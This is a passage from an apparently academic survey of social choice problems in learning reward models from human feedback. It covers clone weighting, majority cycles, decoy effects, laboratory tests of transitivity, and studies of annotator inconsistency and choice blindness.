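Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting each response according to how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Clones therefore share one weight. In the example, giving each copy of z half the weight makes the three scores equal again. They tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, the descriptions with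 the highest average score were about romance before the researchers added clones and about art afterwards. The weighted fit barely changed. They say the study shows only that clones can cause a problem, not how common it is. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls robustness to approximate clones a natural first benchmark for reward learning, and predicts that the problem will grow as models produce more fluent paraphrases.

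Average win rates can also override a majority when there are no clones. Suppose three annotators rank the answers xyz and two rank them yzx. The majority ordering is xyz, since x beats both y and z by three to two and y beats z unanimously. But y has an average win rate of 70%, against 60% for x, so the standard fit scores y highest. A reward model that contradicts the majority is therefore not evidence of a cycle. Some would call y the better outcome, since two annotators rank x last and nobody ranks y last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves more generally that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements that theorists impose on voting rules.

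Xiao and colleagues show that the fit respects the majorities if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The scores then rank responses by the number of pairs they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The same thing happens without relabeling if each pair gets only one vote, and they offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. I would put less weight on that explanation, because the majority's choice is then just the choice of whichever annotator happened to judge the pair.

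In the pool where 60% of annotators rank the options xyz and 40% rank them zyx, the recorded answers match the true majority on all three pairs only 22% of the time.

### Disagreement that a richer model can see

Dong and colleagues' cycle of three two-thirds majorities has log-odds that add up to 3 log 2 instead of 0. They also split a reward model's error in two, using the way the model computes scores. It first turns each response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and then computes the score from those, so two responses with the same features get the same score.

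They start from the excess loss, which measures how much worse the model predicts the pool's choices than a predictor that knows every true percentage. It is the sum of two parts:

- **Embedding loss** comes from responses that people treat differently but the features don't distinguish.
- **Agreement cost** is the remaining error, which arises when the scores don't match the percentages that are visible through the features.

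Suppose the features distinguish the second response in the cycle from the first and third, but not those two from each other. Averaging over responses with the same features makes every percentage 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores are still equal, so the agreement cost is 0.057. The better features move the error from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without reducing the total.

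Dong and colleagues measured both parts on three datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot dialogues). As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total if the larger set includes all the information in the smaller one, because any scores that were possible before are still possible. Where the measured total does rise, either the fitted scores were not the best possible or the new features lost some of the old information. The results are therefore better evidence that the type of error changes than that richer features make reward models worse.

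For Jester and Sushi, Dong and colleagues derived the pairs from each person's own ratings or rankings, so no individual's pairs could form a cycle. Any cycle in the pooled data must come from combining people. But an agreement cost can arise without a cycle. In the pool split 60 to 40 between opposite rankings, the majority preferences form an ordering, yet the log-odds around the three answers add up to about 0.41 instead of 0, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. A high agreement cost therefore doesn't show that Axiom τ fails, even for the pool.

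### How likely majority cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require scores only to rank each pair of responses as the majority does, not to match the percentages. They prove that, if no pair is evenly split, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. When they randomly sampled ways a population could divide among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a cycle.

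A cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove this for three or more annotators, each with a strict ranking drawn independently. In the simplest version, where all rankings are equally likely, the probability of no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of responses.

For three annotators, a short argument gives the same conclusion. Suppose all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce Condorcet's cycle or its reverse, so the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. If a longer list of responses is divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent. With 300 responses there are 100 groups, and the probability that none has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Cycles can also arise among responses from different groups, so the true probability of having none is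 even lower.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings that favour some responses, since annotators are unlikely to rank chatbot answers at random. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator's ranking is built by drawing from the remaining responses one at a time, with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. This condition excludes much of the agreement found among real annotators. For example, if everyone ranks plainly wrong answers below the correct ones, weights within fixed limits cannot describe the rankings.

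The theorem also concerns whether at least one cycle exists, which is likely when there are many responses. If three annotators rank the responses at random, on average one triple in 18 is cyclic, no matter how many responses there are. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so we would expect between six and seven cycles, but scores could still agree with the majority on most pairs. With four responses per prompt, the probability of any cycle is at most 22%.

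They also show that as the number of responses grows, it becomes unlikely that any response beats all the others by majority. With three annotators, the probability is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses. This matters for testing Axiom ρ because the group can't violate Always Chosen on a menu without such a winner. Large menus are therefore less useful for detecting menu effects in a pool than their size suggests.

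### Several orderings in one respondent

Pooling the answers of people who are each consistent can produce inconsistent choices, so a single respondent's inconsistent choices may also come from several consistent orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each comparison was repeated with four wordings and in both orders, and the models had to choose one item every time.

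The first test was whether a single score with independent noise could explain the answers. Any such score satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the test compared how far the models' answers violated this condition with how far answers simulated from a single noisy score did. In nearly all cases, the models' violations were larger than noise allows, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

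Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. In this model, some answers are random, and each of the others follows one of the orderings, chosen at random. To test it, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most cases, the model with several orderings predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry score. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5, depending on the model and task.

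Multiple orderings can reflect confusion about a fact rather than multiple sets of values. For example, Denver is the nineteenth largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the main one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings. The triangle inequality would be a useful further check, since no mixture of orderings can violate it.

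The study includes one human dataset, crowdsourced answers to the dilemmas about the car. The fit divided these answers into three orderings, a split that a single ranking would hide. The largest ordering, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B has only one ordering on this task, which roughly matches the largest human ordering but is unrelated to the third.

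The method is the main thing that carries over to people. A language model's repeated answers to a question all come from one respondent, but the human answers come from a crowd, so the three orderings could belong to three groups of people, or to individuals who apply different principles at different times. Pairwise percentages can't always distinguish these cases. If half a group ranks three answers xyz and half ranks them zyx, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common, or if everyone flips a coin.

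### What annotator identities would allow

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, and needs that person to have judged overlapping menus. Suppose three annotators each judge all three pairs and the full menu for one prompt. This takes 12 judgments instead of three, and lets us compare the pool with its members:

| Pooled answers | Each annotator's own answers | Likely source |
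|---|---|---|
| Cycle | All form orderings | Disagreement |
| Cycle | Some form cycles | Those annotators' preferences, or slips |
| The group rejects a pairwise winner | Everyone picks their own pairwise winner | Disagreement |
| The group rejects a pairwise winner | Someone rejects their own pairwise winner | A menu effect in that person, or a slip |
| No fault | Some have cycles or menu effects | Individual faults that cancel out |

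In the last row, one annotator's choices form a cycle and another's form the reverse cycle, so their votes cancel on every pair and a third annotator with an ordinary ranking decides each result. The pooled answers then look perfectly consistent, even though two of the three annotators are inconsistent.

Slips also make annotators disagree, so some annotators should answer the same question twice. If everyone shares one ranking and makes errors 10% of the time, two annotators disagree on a pair 18% of the time, and one annotator's two answers differ just as often. If the annotators' true preferences on that pair instead split 60 to 40, with the same error rate, two annotators disagree 49% of the time, while one annotator's two answers still differ only 18% of the time. The gap between the two rates measures real disagreement. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will make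 that disagreement look larger than it is.

Knowing which annotator made each choice would also help to recover how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when two annotators have different scores, no method can reliably recover their average scores from anonymous pairwise data, even with unlimited comparisons. Someone with a score gap of 10 between two answers chooses the lower-scored one about once in 22,000 times, and someone with a gap of 20 almost never does, so the pooled percentages are nearly the same for either gap. With identities, we can in principle estimate each person's gap from how often they choose the lower-scored answer, although nobody could collect enough choices for gaps this large.

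If each annotator judges only one pair per prompt, a developer can't detect cycles in an individual's judgments. The developer can still use annotator identities to find people who consistently favour, say, shorter answers across prompts, and then count cycles separately within each group. In the pool split 60 to 40 between opposite rankings, separating the two camps would reduce the rate of recorded cycles from 24% to zero. If separating groups hardly changed the rate, the developer would have to look for another division among the annotators, or for inconsistency within individual annotators.

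## What laboratory experiments show about human choice

To learn how often one person's choices form a cycle or change with the menu, researchers need that person to judge the same few options many times. Psychologists and economists have asked volunteers to do this since the 1960s, mostly with gambles and consumer goods.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The best-known experiment on cycles is Tversky's, from 1969. He used five gambles that traded a bigger prize against a smaller chance of winning it. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reran it with modern prizes, from $28.00 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning to $22.40 with an 11 in 24 chance. Each step along the list takes $1.40 off the prize and adds 1 in 24 to the chance. Tversky expected people choosing between neighboring gambles to overlook the small difference in chances and pick the bigger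 prize. He expected them to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and pick the better chance, which would complete a cycle. The annotator who first discards noticeably less accurate answers and then picks the clearest is choosing in the same way.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their answers. Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time, and by this standard he found cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the result stayed controversial because of Tversky's statistics. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one violation was statistically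 significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

They also object to the standard itself, because someone who switches between consistent rankings can have a majority cycle. They use the triangle inequality instead. For five options, 20 such inequalities describe exactly which choice percentages a mixture of strict rankings can produce. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one, but only one did so by more than chance would explain, and a second was borderline.

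For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. Each student made 818 choices, covering three sets of five gambles and many fillers. That gave 54 sets of answers to test. Students broke at least one inequality in 18 of the 54, but only two violations were significant, both by the same student. With 54 tests at the 5% level, we would expect two or three false alarms by chance.

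This is good evidence that strong, stable cycles are rare, even with gambles designed to produce them, but weaker evidence that people are consistent. One student's answers to the second set of gambles contained 49 cyclic triples out of 200, when coin flips would produce about 50, yet the student didn't break a single inequality. Coin flips give the same percentages as a mixture of all possible rankings, so the test can't reject them. It also can't reject someone who switches between a cycle and its reverse, since that makes every pair 50–50 too. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach, in which a person draws a ranking at random for every choice, with one that also allows for errors.

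Researchers still disagree about what the replications show. *Risky decision making* lists three attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and conclude that many individuals do violate weak stochastic transitivity, in ways predicted by a model in which people compare options one attribute at a time. Part of the disagreement is about which standard of transitivity to apply. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each, their choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality.

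### Using response times to find real cycles

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to settle the matter with response times. People not only take longer over close choices but also make more errors on them, so errors should be more common among slow answers. Suppose that, among the answers a person gave within one second, x won more often than y, and that the same holds for two seconds and for every other time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this person prefers x to y, whatever shape the noise has, as long as it averages out to zero and stronger preferences produce faster answers. In symbols, write q(x, t) for the probability that the person chooses x from the pair and takes no longer than t to do so. The condition is

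q(x, t) ≥ q(y, t) at every t, and q(x, t) > q(y, t) for at least one t.

If the condition reveals a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x, the person's preferences contain a real cycle, which no noisy model with transitive preferences can explain.

Two examples come from an earlier experiment in which people compared each pair of gambles 20 times. The percentages show how often the person chose the first gamble of each pair.

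| Participant 26 | Participant 27 |
|---|---|
| $500 at 29% over $475 at 32%: 55% | $400 at 41% over $425 at 38%: 65% |
| $475 at 32% over $450 at 35%: 80% | $425 at 38% over $450 at 35%: 90% |
| $450 at 35% over $500 at 29%: 60% | $450 at 35% over $400 at 41%: 60% |

Both participants have a majority cycle. For participant 26, the condition fails on the last pair, so the cycle could be noise. For participant 27, it holds on all three pairs, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the cycle is real. The triangle inequality also separates the two participants, and it doesn't require response times. Participant 26's majorities add up to 1.95, which is under the limit of 2, while participant 27's add up to 2.15, which is over it.

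However, the theorem applies to a person's true percentages and response times, and 20 answers give only an estimate of them. Participant 27 chose $450 over $400 in 12 trials out of 20, but a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. A conclusion about any one person is therefore less certain than the theorem implies.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. They looked at every set of gambles that could form a cycle and kept those where the method could determine the person's preference on every pair. This left about 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. On average, 19% of these were real cycles in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one, or roughly 4% and 7 or 8% of all possible cycles. They call their figures a lower bound because there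 may also be real cycles among the sets they excluded.

If someone's choices follow a ranking except on one pair, that pair can create many cycles, so these percentages don't count separate faults. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options in which reversing a single pair creates 100 cycles.

In the most common cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for much more money, which took them back to their original option. Participant 27 did this. Tversky predicted cycles in the opposite direction, but in both cases people treat a series of small differences differently from one large difference.

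### Decoys

The best-studied menu effect is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982. People choose between two options that are about equally good, the target and the competitor. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than the target, but not clearly worse than the competitor, makes people choose the target more often, although hardly anyone chooses the decoy.

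Suppose an annotator judges three answers many times. The target is a detailed answer, the competitor is a brief one, and the decoy is a clumsier version of the detailed answer.

| Menu | Target | Competitor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| target and competitor | 45% | 55% | |
| target and decoy | 95% | | 5% |
| competitor and decoy | | 60% | 40% |
| all three | 54% | 42% | 4% |

If we take the most frequent choice from each menu, the competitor beats the target and both beat the decoy in pairs. These pairwise choices form an ordering, so Axiom τ holds. But the most frequent choice from all three answers is the target, which lost to the competitor in a pair, so Axiom ρ fails. The target's share also rises from 45% to 54% when the decoy is added, which violates regularity, so pooling choices from people who are each consistent can't explain the effect.

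*The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava) explains the effect by supposing that people compare options two at a time and pick the one that wins most often. The target easily beats the decoy, but the competitor doesn't. A reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons could make the same mistake. As we saw earlier, when every pair appears equally often, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. The target's average is 70% and the competitor's is 57.5%, so the model would score the target higher even though the annotator usually prefers the competitor to the target.

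Researchers have reported the attraction effect in shoppers, cats, honeybees and slime moulds, but it does not appear reliably. Rath and colleagues cite several studies that found a weak or reversed effect. In 2014, Huber and colleagues replied that the effect should not appear when people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, when they can't easily see that the decoy is worse than the target, when they differ in which qualities they care about, or when they strongly like or dislike the decoy.

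Rath and colleagues tested how much the attraction effect depends on the decoy being clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. They used pictures of shapes and gave people tasks with a correct answer, which were to find the largest rectangle or the star shape that needed the least extra sand to fill out into a square. When 61 people saw the shapes in pairs, they spotted the decoy more reliably against the target than against the competitor, by 18 percentage points for the stars and 8.5 for the rectangles. When another 42 people chose among three stars, they showed a clear attraction effect. With three rectangles, the effect was weak and not statistically significant.

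In a second paper, *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, the same researchers controlled which comparisons people could make. The screen showed three blurred options, and people clicked to reveal two at a time. Among 40 people choosing consumer goods, the target got 54.6% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. Moving the decoy from one option to the other therefore shifted about 9 in 100 such choices.

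Next, they disabled one comparison at a time for 20 people, who had to find the option with the greatest total bar length:

| Disabled comparison | Target's share against the competitor |
|---|---|
| competitor and decoy | 57% |
| target and competitor | 52%, no clear difference from an even split |
| target and decoy | 42% |

The same kinds of menu therefore produced an attraction effect or its reverse, depending on which comparisons people could make. This is a problem for Axiom ρ, which assumes that the menu alone determines the choice. An annotator could violate the axiom because of how a website lays out the answers.

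The reversal may have a simpler explanation than a change in preferences. People who couldn't compare the target with the decoy directly may have mistaken one for the other, which would have split votes between them, as happens with near-duplicate responses. Vote splitting lowers the target's share, so it can't explain an ordinary attraction effect.

### Which fault is more common

Separate experiments on gambles and decoys can't show whether the same people are more prone to cycles or to menu effects. Manzini and Mariotti, who split the weak axiom for forced choice into No Binary Cycles and Always Chosen, ran an experiment that compared cycles with menu effects in the same people. An early account, *Two-stage Boundedly Rational Choice Procedures*, reports that the large majority of people made choices that were inconsistent with maximising a utility function but consistent with one of two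 procedures that first eliminate some options and then choose among the rest. In their later analysis, they found that menu effects caused more of the irrational choices than cycles did.

Forced choice can exaggerate both faults, since people with no preference have to pick something. The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) avoids this by letting people choose one or more items from each menu. Participants knew that one menu, drawn at random, would count at the end. In one group, 83% had at least one tie in the preferences that best fitted their choices, and the average was more than three ties per person.

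This matters for the attraction effect, which is strongest when people like the target and competitor about equally. Someone who is indifferent between two answers may use the decoy to break the tie. The menu would then seem to have changed their preference, even though they were still indifferent.

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) also let people choose several options and found that ties were widespread. He compared explanations of their choices. In one, people may be unable to compare some options, and in another, they may miss small differences. Either could make a person break only Axiom τ, as Schenone's traveller does. Neither explained more people's choices than an ordinary transitive preference did. But a transitive preference that people could apply differently depending on the menu explained 96% of the choices.

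These experiments suggest that ρ is the more common failure. People like the traveller seem to have been rare in Bouacida's experiment. The 96% figure calls for some caution, though, because an explanation that can change with the menu will fit more choices than a fixed one, whether or not it is true.

Slips would also make menu effects look more common than cycles. In the earlier example with three answers, they produced false menu effects about twice as often as false cycles. To show that real menu effects are more common than real cycles, an experiment would have to repeat the larger menus as well as the pairs, and find a bigger difference than slips would produce.

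### Consistency when people spend a budget

Economists also test consistency by giving people a budget and varying the prices, so that the menu is everything the person can afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that someone who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first. In this setting, WARP forbids two bundles from each being revealed preferred to the other. The generalized axiom, GARP, also forbids longer cycles. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of every good can explain them.

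*Ever since Ellsberg* uses the two axioms to split inconsistency differently from Schenone. A complete preference gives a definite answer for any two bundles, so it can't rank each above the other. The paper therefore treats a WARP violation as a failure of completeness. If purchases contain a longer cycle but no WARP violation, a complete preference can explain them, but only if it isn't transitive, so the paper treats this as a failure of transitivity. The distinction needs at least three goods, because with two goods anyone who violates GARP also violates WARP.

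The data came from 154 people who each made 50 decisions about how to divide their money among three accounts. Only one account would pay out. People knew one account's chance, which was one in three, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. The results were:

- 20 people had no violations at all, and all the other 134 violated WARP.
- The typical (median) person had 4 WARP violations and 10 revealed preference cycles of any length.
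- Only 25 people had any cycle that didn't contain a WARP violation.

Most violations were small. For the typical person, shrinking every budget by 3.6% in the calculation was enough to remove them all. In a similar experiment, 168 people were told all the probabilities and were about equally consistent, with medians of 4 and 7. Not knowing the odds didn't seem to make people contradict themselves more.

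The split in these experiments differs from Schenone's, so this result doesn't add to the evidence that Axiom ρ fails more often than Axiom τ. Completeness can't fail in Schenone's theorem, because the person always picks something. A budget always offers far more than two bundles, so these experiments include none of the pairwise choices that he uses. Someone who prefers bundle x under one budget and bundle y under another may be undecided, may have been influenced by the other bundles on offer, or may have made a mistake. Each person made only one decision for each randomly drawn budget, so the data can't separate these explanations.

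### When people see their own inconsistencies

Researchers can also tell a slip from a real preference by showing people the conflict in their choices and asking what they want to do about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with a reward for answering honestly, and then had them choose between gambles. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit.

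Developers could ask annotators to reconsider inconsistent choices. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, asking about the cycle takes one question, whereas confirming it statistically takes dozens of repeats. But reversing any one of the three choices turns the cycle into an ordering, so becoming consistent doesn't show that the annotator changed the right one. They may pick the choice that is easiest to give up, or try to please whoever asked. If the annotator reviews the three choices and stands by all of them, that is better evidence of a real cycle than the original choices were.

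### From gambles to long answers

Each gamble in these experiments has one prize and one probability, which people can take in at a glance. In the two experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, the average choice took between 1.5 and 2 seconds. Because the choices were so quick, the researchers could ask for many repeats. If each comparison took two minutes of reading, the 818 choices in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues would take about 27 hours per person. People would also remember a striking answer more easily than the difference between a 29% and a 32% chance, so their repeated judgments would be less independent.

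We can't carry the rates over to chatbot answers either. Tversky designed his gambles to produce cycles, and decoy experiments use options that researchers have matched. Two responses to a real prompt may differ so much in quality that almost everyone agrees on the better one, or they may differ in many small ways that no experiment on gambles has tried to imitate. Many of the volunteers also had a reason to care about their choices because they played one of their chosen gambles for real money, while an annotator doesn't have to rely on the answer they pick.

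The experiments are more useful for suggesting where feedback is likely to be inconsistent. Cycles are most likely when answers differ by small steps on two qualities, for example when each answer is slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the last. A decoy could easily arise when a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and one is a worse version of another. But the decoy would affect readers' choices only if they noticed it was worse, and with long technical answers they often won't.

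Reading long answers also differs from looking at shapes on a screen because people have to read the answers one at a time. Rath and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people saw the options one at a time and had to compare each new option with their memory of the earlier ones. The attraction effect reversed. If long answers work the same way, adding a flawed copy of a good answer would make annotators less likely to choose the good one.

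## What studies of preference datasets and annotators have found

Annotators seldom judge the same chatbot answer twice, whereas volunteers in a laboratory will answer the same question 20 times. To measure annotators' consistency, researchers have to look for accidental repeats in existing data or run their own experiments. The results give some evidence about whether annotators have fixed answers, less about cycles, and very little about menu effects.

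Nobody appears to have applied Schenone's split to reward-model data. Dong and colleagues come closest. They separate feedback that a reward model's features fail to capture from feedback that is impossible to fit because it pools disagreement, but this doesn't distinguish Axiom τ from Axiom ρ. Economists have run revealed-preference tests on language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these tests treat the models as economic agents and that the results change with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

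### One person, two scores

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

To match prompts, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts and lower for less similar ones. Two prompts counted as similar if they scored at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. If one person's scores for a similar pair differed by at least 15 points, the pair counted as inconsistent.

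| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

These shares are hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% would be at least that large, however steady the annotators were.

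In PRISM, the matching also compares prompts but not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. The other 70 pairs with identical prompts had different responses, which a careful annotator may well score 15 points apart.

A robustness check at the same 0.9 threshold gives a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent, compared with 19.9% in the smaller pool. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the pools differ so much in size. The average gap they report for PRISM, 23.7 points, fits the 55% better, because if four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 59 points on average.

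The best evidence is a set of 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differ by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
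| A problem with the measurement | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could have a preference about the content, and they acknowledge that others might sort some cases differently. They started from pairs that already differed by 15 points, so the 44 cases show that annotators sometimes contradict themselves but not how often. One person can also account for several pairs, as with the three scores for "Hello".

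### Same request, different words

The 673 PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in three of them the two prompts are the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is meant to be more harmful. For example, one pair has a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it records. Annotators scored the second 23 points higher on average. Anyone who scored the second at least 15 points higher counts towards the 35.7%, although the distinction is sensible.

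On the three equivalent pairs, 17% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair contains two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. About 24% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, and the version that mentioned ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording influenced the group as a whole. Another contains two questions about reverse-engineering an app. About 22% of annotators scored these more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only about one point because the individual differences largely cancelled out.

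These findings challenge the premise that a person has one fixed answer to each question. They are not violations of Axiom τ or Axiom ρ, since one round of ratings can't contain a cycle and the study didn't compare choices from different menus.

An annotator's scores can also be unstable while their choices stay the same. For example, if their score for answer A varies between 60 and 80 and their score for answer B varies between 20 and 40, both answers fail the 15-point test, but the annotator would still pick A over B every time.

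### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They then simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

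The filter doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and gave each annotator a ratio for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of their scores picked at random.

A low ratio means that the annotator gives similar scores to all prompts on the same theme, but some of those prompts deserve higher scores than others. An annotator who gives 40 to a mild request about animal cruelty and 95 to a graphic one has a higher variance than an annotator who gives 95 to both. A high ratio can therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than inconsistency.

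The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, which would mean that inconsistency is biased in one direction. Another possibility is that some strict annotators score everything on a sensitive theme near the top of the scale and so appear consistent. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that unstable answers are the reason. Removing the same number of annotators at random would be a useful comparison, because some verdicts will flip whenever opinion is nearly even.

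### Other explanations for unstable scores

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with wording and content. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who is attentive elsewhere may still pick an arbitrary score for a reply to "Hello".

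Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a better noise model, such as one with a separate error rate for each annotator, could fit the data, but they argue that different causes of inconsistency need different treatment. In their view, developers should discard a score with no opinion behind it, while a score that depends on the wording still contains some information.

The related argument that errors average out over many labels holds for only one of the two pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Averaging removes the swings on the reverse-engineering questions, but the 15-point gap between the reactor requests would remain however many people answered.

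One practical objection is that repeating questions costs money, but Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, though they consider it still central to safety training. They also agree that nobody yet knows how common these inconsistencies are across datasets, or how much they harm the trained models.

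### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for the option you rejected. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons published by Anthropic. Participants saw both responses side by side and selected the better one. In four of the 20 trials, the next page showed only the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

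One participant chose an answer that explained how people came to associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

However, many participants seem to have remembered more than the 91% suggests. Wu had language models compare each justification with both responses, and then checked their classifications by hand:

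| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants defended the content of the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of the swaps. They agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close in quality.

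The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a choice reveals a preference the person holds and would recognise later, but not on the axioms, which concern only what people choose. Someone who instantly forgets every choice, or can't explain any of them, can still satisfy WARP and both of Schenone's axioms.

The 91% doesn't measure label errors either. Participants chose before the swap, and Wu didn't ask them to choose again from the same pair, so the swaps produced no wrong labels. Wu did deliberately flip labels in a separate experiment, before training reward models.

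Choice blindness is a bigger problem for methods that ask annotators about their past choices. If people will defend a choice they never made, an annotator who reviews a cycle and stands by it provides weaker evidence that the cycle is real. Showing both responses again should help, since Wu's participants could not compare the two responses when they wrote their justifications.

Wu cites an earlier experiment with faces in which the swaps influenced people's later choices. If the same happens with text, asking annotators to justify a choice could change their next answer to the same question.

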